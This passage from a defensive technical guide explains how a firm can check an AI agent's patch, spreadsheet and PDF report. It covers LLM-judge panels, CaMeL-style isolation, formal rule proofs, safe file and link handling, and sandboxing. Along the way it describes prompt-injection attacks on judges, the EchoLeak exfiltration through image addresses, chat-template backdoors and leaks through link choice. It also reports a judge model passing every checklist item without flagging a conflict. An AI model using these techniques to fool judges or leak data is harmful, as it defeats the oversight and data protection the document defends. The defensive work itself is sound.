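If *p* is 30%, the attack wins the vote about 13% of the time. If *p* is 60%, it wins about 71% of the time, and the panel does worse than a single judge. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) states that the favourable case assumes each member is right more than half the time and the members err independently. If the same text fools every judge, seven votes protect no better than one.

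In *Adversarial Attacks on LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, Maloyan and Namiot (2025) tested panels of older models with four kinds of attack. The attacks succeeded 33–48% of the time against three judges of the same design, 25–39% against three of different designs, and 10–19% against seven of different designs. Diversity therefore seems to help, although the paper lists only five judge models and it is unclear how they assembled a panel of seven. Attacks written for one open model also worked on another 50–63% of the time, so the errors of different models are far from independent.

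### Attackers who adapt

Many defences do well in tests because the tests use old attacks that the defences' designers already knew. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) adapted their attacks to each of 12 published defences, using automated search, reinforcement learning and a competition with more than 500 human participants. The attack success rates originally reported for most of the defences were near zero, but the adapted attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them. Delimiters, StruQ, a later version of SecAlign and several detectors all failed. PIGuard stopped more attacks than the other detectors but still let 71% through.

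Shi, Huang and colleagues (2024) had already automated attacks on judges in *Optimization-based Prompt Injection Attack to LLM-as-a-Judge*. They used optimisation to write text that made the small model Mistral-7B pick the attacker's answer 90.8% of the time on a standard set of questions.

Nasr and colleagues assume an attacker with plenty of computing power and, in many of their tests, feedback on each attempt. An agent that submits one report and never sees the score is in a much weaker position. A model being trained with an LLM judge deciding its reward is in a stronger position, because it gets a score for each of thousands of attempts and training reinforces whatever wording the judge scores highly. Nasr and colleagues mostly tested chat models and agents rather than judges, and their 12 defences did not include a panel, so their figures may not apply exactly here.

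Systems designed to limit the consequences when the model is fooled have done better in newer adaptive tests. *AutoDojo* (2026), a benchmark that generates new attacks for each defence, found that attacks succeeded less than 10% of the time against every model it tested under one such design, CaMeL. Against GPT-4o mini with no defence, its attacks succeeded 52% of the time.

### Limiting what a fooled judge can do

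Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, start from the principle that once a model has read untrusted text, that text must not be able to trigger any harmful action. They doubt that general-purpose agents built on current models can offer reliable guarantees, so they restrict what the agent can do. The firm could apply their approach to the PDF report as follows.

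1. A separate program extracts the text of the report in a sandbox.
2. A fresh copy of the judge receives the rubric and that text. It has no tools, no network connection and no access to the rest of the agent's folder.
3. The judge answers by filling in fixed fields, each with a short list or range of allowed values.
4. Ordinary code checks every field and discards anything else the judge has written.
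5. Ordinary code combines the answers with the other test results, under a rule that the firm set in advance.

The second step makes the judge a quarantined model. If the report contains an order to email the customer database to a stranger, the judge can't carry it out because it has no access to the database or to email. Using a fresh copy of the judge for each file also stops the PDF from affecting the spreadsheet's score. The judge answers in fixed fields because a free-text summary could carry the planted order to the next model or person that reads it, while a number from 0 to 10 can't.

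But it can be the wrong number. For example, the report might cite a real tax rule that does not apply to the firm's products and contain a planted sentence that fools the judge.

| Field | Allowed values | Correct answer | Fooled judge's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tax rule cited | One of the rules on the firm's list | Reduced rate for books | Reduced rate for books |
| Does the rule justify the change? | Yes, no, unclear | No | Yes |
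| Score | Whole number from 0 to 10 | 3 | 9 |

Both sets of answers pass the check in step 4. The schema, which lists the fields and their allowed values, guarantees that an answer has the right form, but not that it is true. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues find the same weakness in a system for screening CVs, where a candidate can trick the quarantined model into reporting many years of experience. They point out that a malicious CV can raise only its own ranking, which a good-looking CV could do anyway. That limit may reassure a recruiter who fears that one applicant will sabotage the others, but it doesn't help a verifier, whose job is to distinguish a good report from one that only looks good.

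The firm can limit the harm from a wrong score by letting a low score block the release but not letting a high one approve it. Fooling the judge then removes one check and leaves the others in place. The firm can also require the judge to quote the passage behind each answer. Ordinary code then checks that the quotation appears in the PDF and that the tax rule matches the official text. This catches invented evidence, but not a real passage that the judge has misread.

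Some checks take several steps and need tools. The firm might want a model to find the tax rule cited in the report, look it up in an official database and email a comparison to the accountant. Debenedetti and colleagues designed CaMeL in 2025 for tasks like this. It separates control flow, the order in which the steps happen, from data flow, the movement of values between them. *CaMeLoT* (2026), which extends CaMeL, describes the mechanism, and in the firm's case it would work like this:

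1. A privileged model sees only the firm's request. It writes a short program for the whole task without reading the report.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program. When it reaches the line that needs the report, it calls a quarantined model to extract the name of the tax rule.
3. The interpreter stores the answer in a variable with a tag that records where the value came from and who may read it. The privileged model never sees the answer.
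4. Before each use of a tool, a policy written in ordinary code examines the tool, the values going into it and their tags, and allows or refuses the call.

An instruction in the PDF cannot add a step, because the program already exists. If a planted sentence replaced the accountant's email address with another, a suitable policy would block any message to an address that came from the report. According to *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026), CaMeL is much more secure than delimiters and similar defences, with a comparatively modest loss of usefulness.

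False data is harder to stop than false instructions. *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (2026) tested CaMeL with planted text that imitated genuine data. The attacks succeeded 49.1% of the time with no defence. Separating the two models reduced this to 25.0%, and attacks still succeeded because the planted text caused the quarantined model to extract the wrong values. Tags and policies in their normal form reduced the rate only to 23.1%. A strict version reduced it to zero by also tracking indirect influence, such as when an untrusted value determines which branch of the program runs. However, according to the paper, complete policies are much harder to write for real settings.

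A verifier can use the strict version to protect its email and files, but not its score. The score has to depend on the report, so a policy that blocked all influence from untrusted text would block every verdict.

### Rules that hold for any output

The firm can go further and prove that certain rules hold whatever the judge answers. Shashank (2026), in *FCP*, presents the Formal Context Protocol, a method for checking AI-made artefacts against the original request. For an agent, it translates the software around the model into a logical circuit and treats the model's output as a free input, which may take any value at all. A proof about the circuit then covers every possible output, including those of a model that is following a planted order. Each rule falls into one of three classes:

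- A rule is enforced if it holds for every output of the model.
- It is delegated if some outputs would break it, but it holds as long as the model's own output complies with it.
- It is broken if it can fail even when the model complies.

Shashank tried this on an assistant that handles returns for an online store, with seven tools and nine checkable rules. In a version that passed the model's requests straight to the tools, every rule was delegated, and the solver found an output that paid a $406 refund in the first turn. A version with 91 lines of guarding code enforced eight of the rules, but violated the ninth because Shashank had deliberately written two contradictory instructions. Ordinary testing would have given little hint of the difference between the versions, because in 18 trial runs three Claude models ignored a planted note and the guard never had to block anything. The experiment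 covers only one small agent, but the proof doesn't depend on how well those models behaved.

In the invoicing case, the firm's release code might say

release = tests passed AND score ≥ 7

The code enforces the rule "never release a patch that fails its tests", because the whole expression is false whenever the tests fail, whatever score from 0 to 10 the judge gives. The rule "release only if the report explains the tax rules correctly" is delegated to the judge, so it holds only while the judge scores correctly, even if the surrounding code has been proved correct.

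A judge can also fail at a delegated rule without being attacked. Shashank asked Claude Opus to judge three product-launch emails against a set of instructions that, read literally, no email could satisfy. The instructions required a greeting, three features and a benefit for each, all in fewer than seven sentences. The judge marked all 33 checklist items as passes. It excluded the greeting from the sentence count, which is a defensible reading, but did not report that every email failed if the greeting was counted.

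## How are documents, links and macros examined safely?

Before a language model can judge the agent's PDF report, another program must open the file and extract its text, which exposes that program to everything else in the file. The spreadsheet, the report's links and even the plain-text README pose the same problem, because nobody can look at them without software.

### Why opening a file can amount to running a program

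A file does nothing on its own, but the program that opens it may act on its contents. Some formats are designed to contain code. Excel can run macros and a web browser can run scripts, so opening such a file can start the code inside it.

Other files exploit a bug in the viewer. A viewer has to work out where each picture, font and table begins and ends, and an unusual file can make a faulty viewer write data to the wrong part of its memory. An attacker who controls that data can sometimes take over the viewer, so a file can be dangerous even if it has no macros, scripts or links.

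An ordinary viewer depends on so much software that such mistakes are likely. The nonprofit Freedom of the Press Foundation maintains Dangerzone, a free program that turns suspicious documents into safe copies for journalists. Its developers found 283 software packages in the sandbox of one version, although they had asked for only five. One of the extras was GStreamer, an audio and video toolkit. *Dangerzone 0.8.1 is out* (Freedom of the Press Foundation, 2024) announced an urgent update because of flaws in GStreamer.

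Dangerzone's designers assume that determined attackers will find a flaw in the program that opens a document and take control of that program (Métaireau, Pyrgiotis and Perot, 2024, *Safe Ride into the Dangerzone*). The firm can make the same assumption about any program that opens the agent's files.

### Active content by file type

| File | What can act | Possible effect on the check |
|---|---|---|
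| Word or Excel file with macros | Small programs stored in the file | They run with the permissions of whoever opens it |
| Word file with an external template | An address from which Word fetches a template on opening | The template brings in macros that were absent when the firm scanned the file |
| Spreadsheet with formulas | Formulas that read other files or web addresses | Figures change after the check, or data leaves in a request |
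| Plain table (CSV) | Cells that begin with an equals sign | The spreadsheet program treats text as a formula |
| PDF | Scripts, forms, attachments and actions that start on opening | The viewer contacts outside addresses or alters what the page shows |
| HTML page | Scripts, and images stored on other sites | The browser runs the scripts and fetches the images |
| SVG drawing | Scripts inside the picture file | A browser runs them if someone opens the file directly, but not if a web page shows it as an ordinary image |
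| Archive | File names and shortcuts that decide where the contents go | Unpacking overwrites files elsewhere on the machine |
| Pickle model file | Instructions for rebuilding Python objects | Loading the model runs code |

Archives need careful handling because the agent's whole folder may arrive as one. *From Attack Surface to Defense Architecture* (2026), an analysis of the software around coding agents, describes several ways archives cause harm. An archive records a name and folder for each file, and an unsafe unpacking program uses these without checking them. If a name points outside the intended folder, the program could overwrite a file elsewhere, such as one of the firm's tests. The unpacking program should work out each file's full destination before writing it, and refuse any file that falls outside the folder and any shortcut to another location.

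A small archive can also expand until it fills the disk. The size stated in its header may be false, so the unpacking program has to count the bytes as it extracts them and stop at a limit that includes the contents of any nested archives. A program can have a name ending in ".txt", so the firm can identify each file by its contents and reject it if the name doesn't match. But some files are valid in two formats at once. For those, the firm has to decide in advance which program will read the file, and convert it before any other program opens it.

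The agent might also deliver a trained model, for example one that sorts invoices by type. Many Python programs store models with pickle, a format that records the steps for rebuilding an object. Those steps can call functions, so loading a pickle file can run a program, and Python's documentation warns against loading pickle data from untrusted sources. The safetensors format avoids this by storing only a header, which gives each array's name, number type, shape and position, followed by the numbers. The loader checks that the positions fit inside the file and copies the numbers into memory without calling any functions chosen by the file's creator.

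A safetensors file holds only arrays, so the code that defines how the model uses them has to come from somewhere else, preferably from a library the firm already trusts. If the agent supplies only a pickle file, someone has to load it once to convert it, and should do so in a sandbox.

A safe format for the numbers also leaves the rest of the package unchecked. Many language models come with a chat template, a short program that arranges the conversation before the model reads it. *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates* (2026) tested templates that checked the user's question for an ordinary phrase and, if it was there, added a hidden instruction to include an attacker's web address in the answer. No model produced the address without the phrase, but when it was present, models produced a visible address about 90% of the time on average, and one hidden in a comment 81% of the time.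 A test without the phrase would have found nothing wrong. The firm should replace the template with its own or review it as code.

### Block, rebuild or flatten

The least disruptive way to examine a file safely is to leave it unchanged and stop its active parts from running. Office's Protected View opens a file read-only in a restricted process, with macros turned off, until the user enables editing. Office has also blocked macros by default in files from the internet since 27 July 2022, according to Windows Central's *Microsoft Office will block macros from the web by default*. Users could previously start these macros with a single click. They now see a message that the source is untrusted and a button leading to more information, according to Microsoft's *Macros from the internet are blocked by default in Office*.

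Microsoft's *Block suspicious macros in Office on Windows 10 S* explains that Office relies on a label from Windows to identify where a file came from. The cases it lists include downloads, attachments from outside the organisation and files from public shares. A spreadsheet that the agent created on the firm's own server may fit none of these cases and carry no label, because nobody downloaded it. Some unpacking programs also fail to copy the label from an archive to the files inside it. The firm should therefore block macros in everything the agent produces, whatever the label.

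Blocking loses little, but the dangerous part stays in the file and becomes active again if someone enables it. Blocking also doesn't fix bugs in the viewer.

Content disarm and reconstruction goes further by building a new file. A program takes the original apart and copies across only the kinds of element on a permitted list. For a spreadsheet, the list might contain text, numbers and cell formats. This follows the principle of fail-safe defaults, because the program drops any element that its designers didn't think of.

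The rebuilt file has no macros, attachments or outside connections, and any digital signature on the original no longer matches. The firm has to choose between keeping formulas, which keeps their risks, and replacing them with their results, which hides how the agent got its figures. The rebuilding program has to read the hostile file, so it needs a sandbox as much as any viewer does. It should decode each picture and save it again, because a direct copy could carry an attack on the next program that displays it.

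Flattening discards everything except the appearance of the page. Dangerzone does it as follows, according to Freedom of the Press Foundation's *Pwning Santa before the bad guys do* (2025):

1. Dangerzone starts a container with a second sandbox inside it, and passes in the document without opening it.
2. Inside, the office program LibreOffice converts the document to a PDF, and another program turns each page into pixels.
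3. The sandbox returns the pixels.
4. Outside the sandbox, Dangerzone makes images from the pixels, recognises the text in them if the user wants a searchable copy, and assembles a new PDF.

Dangerzone's container has no network connection, so a hijacked viewer can't send the document to anyone. The viewer could still return a harmful file, so Dangerzone accepts only pixels from the container, which contain no commands. In FOSDEM's *Dangerzone containers that contain containers that contain attackers* (2025), a recorded conference talk, a developer explains that this restriction is needed because nobody outside the sandbox knows what has happened in it.

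Freedom of the Press Foundation's bounties show where it expects attacks to succeed. In December 2025 it offered $300 for a document that could read a marker file in the sandbox where pages become pixels, which it expected someone to achieve eventually. It offered $1,000 for reading a marker in the surrounding container and $1,700 for one on the host machine. A more realistic test came in April 2026, when researchers published a flaw that let any user take full control of most Linux systems. The foundation's *April is the cruelest month* (2026) reports that the attack failed against Dangerzone because the inner sandbox doesn't support the feature that contained the flaw.

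Freedom of the Press Foundation's *Dangerzone for Journalists* compares Dangerzone's output to a photocopy. The copy has no formulas or macros, but it may still contain identifying marks that are part of the picture, such as the tiny dots some printers add. Dangerzone also "can't tell you if a file is safe", because it copies the original without assessing it. It needs a modest amount of storage. The Eclectic Light Company's *How to open a suspicious document or app* (2026) gives the size of the Mac version as 2.2 GB.

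Flattening creates two further problems for a verifier. A hijacked sandbox can return a false image of a page, such as one with a different tax rate, and the host cannot detect this. The check also covers only the flattened copy, so if the accountant approves that PDF and the firm then circulates the original, people will open a file that nobody has checked.

### Links

Opening a link sends its address to another computer. OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026) points out that websites commonly record the full address of each request. An address containing a customer's name or an invoice total therefore gives that information to the site's owner, even if the page never loads. A visit also reveals that someone opened the report, when, and from which network. The address may redirect to another site, and the page can change after the check or vary between visitors.

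A link can leak private data even if nobody clicks it. The developer Willison (2024) describes how chat programs fetch a link to prepare a preview of the page. If an attacker can make a chatbot post an address containing private data, fetching the preview leaks the data. Applications that post messages to Slack can turn previews off. Images in emails and web pages carry the same risk because many programs load them automatically.

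EchoLeak, an attack on Microsoft's office assistant Copilot, combined automatic image loading with prompt injection. In *EchoLeak*, Reddy and Gujral (2025) reconstruct the attack from the findings of the company Aim Security. An outsider sends an employee an ordinary-looking email containing planted instructions. Later, when the employee asks Copilot a question, Copilot reads the email together with internal files and writes an answer that includes an image. The image's address contains confidential data, which the employee's software sends out when it tries to load the image. The attack got past four safeguards, each of which relied on a false assumption.

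| Safeguard | Assumption that failed |
|---|---|
| Filter for planted instructions | An attack looks different from normal business email |
| Removal of outside links from answers | The filter knows every way of writing a link |
| Need for a click | Data leaves only when a person follows a link |
| List of sites from which images may load | A permitted site won't pass the request on to another |

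Aim Security reported the problem privately to Microsoft in January 2025. Microsoft fixed it on its own servers in May, and the details became public in June. Reddy and Gujral call it the first real-world exploit of its kind, but it was a demonstration against a real product, and there is no evidence that anyone used it on customers. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) notes that Microsoft rated its severity 9.3 out of 10, while the US vulnerability database lists it as 7.5. The same paper describes ShadowLeak, a related attack on ChatGPT's research agent. In that attack, the request came from OpenAI's servers, so a company watching its own network might have seen nothing.

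Reddy and Gujral recommend better filters, clearer marking of outside text and tighter control of what may load. Tighter control seems the most dependable, because attackers have often beaten filters and markings. Microsoft (2025) similarly distinguishes probabilistic defences, which make an attack less likely, from deterministic ones, which rule out a particular outcome. It uses both, and blocks known routes such as image addresses to limit the effect of a successful injection. The firm's simplest deterministic defence is a viewer with no network connection, because it can't load the image, whatever its address.

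#### OpenAI's safeguards for agents

An AI agent that does research needs network access, so OpenAI had to decide which addresses the agent may open. A list of trusted sites was not enough because many reputable sites redirect visitors elsewhere. A strict list would also produce frequent warnings, which people learn to click through without reading.

OpenAI lets its agent open a link automatically if the exact address is in a collection of addresses that are already public. A separate crawler, with no access to conversations or accounts, builds this collection. An address newly composed from a user's private data is very unlikely to be in it. If an address is missing, the agent tries another source or the user sees a warning. OpenAI's *Designing agents to resist prompt injection* adds that the warning can show the user what information would be sent. OpenAI's *ChatGPT generated links* explains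 that ChatGPT asks for confirmation of every link to sites that ask not to be catalogued.

OpenAI presents this as protection against quiet leaks through the web address, and doesn't promise that the page is truthful or free of planted instructions. *OpenAI Explains URL-Based Data Exfiltration Mitigations in New Paper*, a post on the security blog Embrace The Red, explains that even the protection against leaks is incomplete, because an attacker who owns many public pages can learn something from which one the agent opens. A choice among *n* pages conveys at most log₂ *n* bits, so one visit to a site with 1,024 pages can reveal up to 10 bits, enough to identify one customer among a thousand. The post suggests stopping the agent from opening the same address twice in a session, which would slow such a leak but not end it.

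Other developers have restricted where an address may come from. Willison (2026) describes how an attack on the web-fetching tool in Anthropic's Claude extracted a user's name, home city and employer. Anthropic fixed the vulnerability by preventing the tool from following links in pages it had fetched. Willison also reports that OpenAI now offers a Lockdown Mode, which limits outgoing requests. Both measures make an agent less useful for open-ended research, but they would have little effect on a verifier checking a few citations.

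#### A procedure for the report's links

This is how the firm can check whether the tax rules cited in the PDF exist and support the change to the invoices.

1. A program in the sandbox extracts every address as text, along with the words that the report displays for it, and opens none of them.
2. Ordinary code rejects any address that isn't on an approved official site. Where possible, the firm looks the rule up by its number on that site and uses the address it finds there. The agent's link then serves only as a hint, and nothing the agent wrote goes out in the request.
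3. A separate service fetches the page. It has no passwords, no saved logins and no access to the firm's internal network, and it checks each redirect in the same way as the first address.
4. The service saves the page, records the time and the final address, and computes a hash.
5. The accountant and the language-model judge read the saved copy, which remains untrusted data.

*From Attack Surface to Defense Architecture* describes a trap in the third step. Computers look up a site's name to find its numerical address, and that address can change between lookups. A name could lead to a public site when the service checks it and to a machine inside the firm when the service connects. The service should look up the name once, check the address, and connect to that same address.

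Saving the page lets everyone judge the same text, even if the site changes later. But the site may have shown the service something different from what it would show a person, so the firm may want a second copy from an independent web archive when a lot depends on the page.

Some links carry instructions to an AI assistant. Security researchers at Microsoft found "Summarize with AI" buttons that open an assistant with a prompt already filled in, telling it to remember the company behind the button as a trusted source. They counted more than 50 such prompts from 31 companies in 14 industries. If the agent's report included a button for verifying its conclusions with an assistant, clicking it would open the assistant with a prompt the agent had written.

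### What people see and what machines read

A file can also mislead a verifier by showing different content to a person and to a program. In a PDF or web page, for example, white text on a white background is invisible to a reader but remains in the extracted text, where it can influence a language-model judge.

Single characters can be invisible too. Unicode, the standard that gives a number to every character in the world's writing systems, includes many that control layout and have no visible shape. *Data Provenance Auditing of Fine-Tuned Large Language Models with a Text-Preserving Technique* (2025) tested 235 control and formatting characters in a terminal, a text document and a CSV file, and kept the 130 that were invisible in all three. The paper cautions that some of these may show up in other programs, so text that looks clean in one editor may still contain hidden characters.

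*What You See Is Not Always What You Get* (2024) sorts deceptive characters in source code into four types: those that reorder the text on the screen, those that are invisible, those that delete adjacent characters from view, and those that look identical to a different letter. For example, a patch could use a lookalike letter from another alphabet to define a second function whose name appears to be "calculate_tax", and a reviewer who has read the real function might assume that the program calls that one.

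Unicode has characters that switch the direction of display, because Arabic and Hebrew run from right to left and often appear in the same line as English. *Trojan Source*, published in 2021 by the Cambridge researchers Boucher and Ross Anderson (not the Anderson who wrote the 1972 Air Force report), showed that these characters can make code appear in a different order from the one the compiler reads. A check on the tax rate may look like working code but actually be inside a comment, which the compiler ignores. Light Blue Touchpaper's announcement of the work, also titled *Trojan Source*, points out that important open-source projects depend on people reading every change. Careful reading doesn't help if the screen shows something different from what the compiler reads. Through the same trick, a person who agrees to let an agent run a command may be approving a different command from the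 one displayed.

Banning all such characters would also block legitimate text in several languages. Boucher and Anderson, in *Some Vulnerabilities are Invisible*, propose a narrower rule, under which programming languages would forbid comments and pieces of text that change the display direction without changing it back. They also want editors and code-hosting sites to mark direction controls and confusable letters visibly. The Unicode organisation later issued guidance for designers of languages and editors in *Unicode Source Code Handling* (Leroy and Davis, 2024). The firm's invoicing program may need no right-to-left text in its code, in which case the firm can reject any patch that adds direction controls.

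Even displaying a plain-text file can be risky. A terminal, the window in which programmers type commands, interprets certain character sequences as instructions to change a colour or move the cursor. Nguyen (2026), in *"cat readme.txt" is not safe in iTerm2*, reports a flaw in a popular Mac terminal that let a malicious text file run code when someone displayed it. The terminal could treat text printed on the screen as a message from another part of the software. OpenAI's coding agent Codex found the flaw. Dangerzone replaces the character that begins these instruction sequences with a harmless symbol before printing anything from a document, and the firm can do the same before anyone reads the agent's README.

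### The spreadsheet and the PDF

A modern Excel file is an archive of smaller files, so a program in the sandbox first unpacks the agent's spreadsheet within fixed limits and lists its contents. Suppose it finds the macro, a link to an outside workbook and several hundred formulas. The firm asked only for the figures, so the program can discard the macro and the link. It then reads the cells as data, without opening Excel.

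A spreadsheet cell with a formula usually stores both the formula and its last calculated result. The file format doesn't require them to match. An agent that creates the file with a script may write results that it worked out elsewhere, and a mistake in either the formula or the result can go unnoticed.

| Source of the total | Amount |
|---|---|
| Result stored in the agent's file | £880 |
| Agent's formula, calculated again | £960 |
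| Firm's own calculation from its sales records | £880 |

Someone viewing the file in Protected View would see £880 and approve it. When a colleague later enabled editing, Excel would recalculate and the customer would receive a bill for £960. Flattening the spreadsheet would have kept the £880 and removed the faulty formula from view. The firm should compare all three amounts for every invoice. If they agree, it can copy the checked numbers into a new file with no formulas and release that file.

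The PDF needs different handling because its appearance matters. In the sandbox, one program extracts the text and links, while Dangerzone's method turns the pages into pixels. Text recognition on the pixels produces a second version of the text, close to what a person sees, and the firm compares the two versions. If the first contains a sentence that is missing from the second, such as "the finance team has already approved this change", somebody has probably hidden it.

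A difference between the two versions can have an innocent cause. PDFs often contain invisible descriptions of pictures for blind readers, and text recognition makes mistakes. It might read a rate of 5% as 6%, which would matter a great deal here. The firm can have a person look at each unexplained difference, and require both versions to agree on any figure that the check depends on. The judge then receives the text recognised from the pages, so white-on-white instructions don't reach it. Visible instructions still reach it, and so might instructions in very faint print that the software can read but a person would overlook.

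### When the macro is the deliverable

Suppose the firm had asked for the macro so that its accountants could recalculate the invoices every month. Blocking the macro makes the delivery useless, rebuilding the file removes the macro, and flattening the file leaves only a picture of a spreadsheet. The firm therefore has to treat the macro as a program. Someone extracts the code as text, checks it for deceptive characters and reads it. The firm then runs the macro in a sandbox on copies of past invoices whose correct totals are known.

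Reading a macro's source code may not show what will run. An Office file can also store the macro in compiled form, and Office may run that form without checking that it matches the source. A reviewer could therefore approve code that differs from what the accountants run. To avoid this, the firm can copy the reviewed source into a new, empty workbook and let its own copy of Office compile it. The firm should then test that workbook, since it is the one the accountants will use.

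The firm's own macro block must also allow the macro to run. The security company VMRay's guide *What has Microsoft changed about Office macros?* explains that Office checks whether a file is in a trusted location, whether the user has trusted the document before, and whether it has a valid digital signature. A trusted folder is convenient, but Office will trust any file saved there, which could include the agent's next, unchecked version. A signature is stricter because it stops matching if the macro changes. The firm should keep the signing key outside the quarantine and sign only the version whose hash appears beside the passing verdict.

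Once Office accepts the signature, the macro runs with nearly all the permissions of the accountant who opens it. It only needs to read invoices and write totals, but Office has no simple way to limit it to that, so it could also open other files or contact the internet. For a calculation this simple, the firm might do better to ask the agent instead for a small program that runs on a server, reads one table and returns another. The accountants would lose the convenience of a button in Excel, but the firm could limit the program to those two tables.

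## How is untrusted code run with minimal permissions?

The firm can read the agent's spreadsheet without opening Excel, but it has to run the patch to test it. While the patch recalculates the invoices, it can also do anything else its permissions allow. The firm therefore has to set those permissions before running the patch, and enforce them from somewhere the patch can't access.

### Why screening the code is not enough

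Screening a patch for dangerous operations and running it normally if none are found would be simpler, but the screen can miss some. The business-data tool that NVIDIA's testers took over used such a screen. According to NVIDIA, the screen permitted certain trusted libraries, but those libraries had loaded untrusted ones, which the generated code could reach through them. The testers also encoded some operations so that they became recognisable only when the program ran, after the screen had finished.

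The library's maintainers released a fix for the screen in July 2024 and confirmed on 20 November that it stopped NVIDIA's original demonstration. Five days later, NVIDIA sent them a new one that got through. The maintainers also added an extension that runs the code in a container and a language model that tries to judge whether code is safe. NVIDIA thinks the language model can also be bypassed.

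Mathematicians have known since the 1930s that no procedure can predict, for every program, whether it will ever stop. The same limit applies to predicting whether a program will delete a file. A screen that blocks all harmful programs before they run must therefore reject some harmless ones too, and in practice it would reject a lot of ordinary code, which also opens files and starts other programs. A sandbox allows or refuses each action when the program attempts it, so it doesn't have to predict what the program will do.

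The limits must also cover every program that the patch starts. An application can inspect a command before running it, but can't inspect the programs that the command then starts. NVIDIA's *Practical Security Guidance for Sandboxing Agentic Workflows and Managing Execution Risk* therefore recommends enforcing limits in the operating system, where they apply to every process in the sandbox, however it was started.

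### From system-call filters to separate machines

The kernel is the core of an operating system and controls files, memory and the network. A program must send the kernel a request, called a system call, to open a file or start another program. Sandboxes differ mainly in which kernel receives these calls and how many kinds of call it accepts.

#### Filters and Landlock

The lightest method runs the patch on the firm's own kernel but restricts what it can do. A Linux feature called seccomp blocks any system call on a list. The container program Docker uses it to block about 40 to 50 of roughly 340 calls by default, according to the blog post *Let's discuss sandbox isolation*. A second feature, Landlock, restricts a program to certain folders and network ports, and the program can't lift the restriction.

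Some requests are hard to judge with a fixed list, such as when the patch asks to connect to an address stored in its own memory. A supervisor could check the address and approve the call, but another part of the patch might replace the address before the kernel reads it. The supervisor in *Sandlock* (Wang and Zheng, 2026) avoids this by copying the address, checking the copy and using that copy to make the connection itself. Sandlock combines this supervisor with seccomp and Landlock, and needs no administrator rights. It added about 5 milliseconds to a program's start-up time on an ordinary workstation and did not measurably slow the Redis database.

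The permitted calls still go to the firm's kernel. If the kernel's code for writing files has a flaw, a patch with permission to write a file might exploit that flaw to take over the machine. Wang and Zheng say their tool does not protect against kernel flaws, and they recommend running hostile code in a small virtual machine when many users share the computer.

#### Containers

A container adds two more kernel features. Namespaces give the program a separate file tree, process list and network, so the patch can't see the firm's other programs. Control groups cap its memory, processor time and number of processes. But containers share the host's kernel, so a flaw in it endangers the host and every other container. Developers sometimes run containers in "privileged" mode to make awkward software work, which removes much of the protection.

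#### gVisor

Google's gVisor puts a substitute kernel between the container and the host's kernel. The substitute is an ordinary program that handles the patch's system calls itself and makes a much narrower set of requests to the host. As METR's *Isolation Levels* explains, an attack on a Linux kernel flaw therefore reaches gVisor's separate implementation instead of the host's kernel. To reach the host, an attacker would need to exploit a flaw in gVisor and then usually another in the layers beneath it.

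The extra layer slows programs down. *Caging the Agents* (2026), a paper on AI agents in healthcare, reports that gVisor added 2 to 5 milliseconds to each new network connection and slowed sequential file reading by about 20–40%. Those agents spent most of their time waiting for a language model, so the delay hardly mattered. It could matter more for a test suite that reads thousands of small files.

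#### Small virtual machines

A virtual machine has its own kernel, and the processor's hardware features keep its memory separate from the host's. Amazon Science's *How AWS’s Firecracker virtual machines work* (2020) contrasts this with containers, which give code direct access to some of the host kernel's functions. To reach the host, a patch that took over the virtual machine's kernel would still have to break through the monitor, the host program that runs the machine and imitates its disk and other devices.

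Amazon's Firecracker keeps the monitor small by leaving out devices that cloud programs don't need. In 2019, the Linux news site LWN put it at about 50,000 lines of code, against well over a million for the widely used monitor QEMU. In *Firecracker*, Agache, Brooker and colleagues (2020) report that each virtual machine needs less than 5 MB of extra memory and starts running application code in under 125 milliseconds, and that one host can create up to 150 per second. The firm still shares the processor, the monitor and the host's virtualisation software with the patch.

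A stronger boundary isn't always slower to start. Wang and Zheng list these approximate start-up times, although their own benchmarks covered only Sandlock and Docker:

| Sandbox | Main mechanism | Start-up time |
|---|---|---|
| Sandlock | Filters and Landlock | 6 ms |
| Firejail or Bubblewrap | Namespaces and filters | 30 ms |
| Firecracker | Virtual machine | 100 ms |
| gVisor | Substitute kernel | 200 ms |
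| Docker without administrator rights | Container | 300 ms |

These differences matter for an agent that runs dozens of short commands a minute. They are negligible for a test suite that takes several minutes, so the firm can test the patch in a virtual machine. Monitoring may add more delay than the boundary itself. In one of METR's virtual-machine setups, each program waits to start until the system has recorded it. With this wait, a loop that started programs one after another on half a processor started about 35 a second, compared with about 410 without it.

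A service that checks thousands of scripts can save time with snapshots. *Readie* (2026) copies each container from a saved one that has already loaded most of what the script needs. This reduced start-up delay and total running time in tests on 15,000 scripts. The paper also warns that sharing live memory between requests can weaken the isolation between them. A verifier should take its snapshots before any artefact has entered the sandbox.

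#### Separate hardware

A separate computer shares no kernel, memory or processor with the firm's other work. This removes side channels, in which a program infers secrets from effects such as timing on shared hardware. The computer still needs a connection to carry files in and results out, and hostile code might alter its firmware, which wiping the disk would not repair.

None of METR's hardened sandboxes can give the code inside them access to a GPU, so a trained model that needs one has to run in an ordinary container. To compensate, METR suggests either blocking internet access, monitoring more closely and requiring human approvals, or using dedicated machines.

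#### WebAssembly

WebAssembly is hard to place in this order because it restricts the program rather than the operating system around it. A compiler translates the code into a simple instruction set, and a runtime gives it a block of memory and only the functions the host supplies. If the host supplies no function for opening files, the program can't open them. This guarantee depends on the runtime being free of flaws, and the runtime's process still uses the host's kernel.

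It suits small calculations, such as a replacement for the agent's invoice macro, but is less suitable for the patch, because a large existing program may depend on libraries and test tools that need a full operating system.

### What the patch may do

A virtual machine can have full internet access and a folder of passwords, so naming a technology doesn't settle what the patch may do. A guide from AI Engineer, a developer-conference organisation, recommends writing the permissions as testable claims, such as what may enter, what may leave and what survives afterwards. The list below is an example for the patch. Its numbers are invented, and the firm would set its own after timing the unpatched program.

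| Permission | Setting | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Network | None | The calculation needs only local files, and a connection could carry data out |
| Inputs | Program and sample invoices, read-only | The patch can't damage the files that later tests use |
| Scratch space | One temporary folder of 1 GB | Compilers and tests must write somewhere, but shouldn't be able to fill the disk |
| User | Unprivileged, with no way to gain privileges | Many ways out of a sandbox start from administrator powers |
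| Credentials | None | The patch can't leak or use a password that isn't there |
| Time | 10 minutes | An endless loop ends as a failed check |
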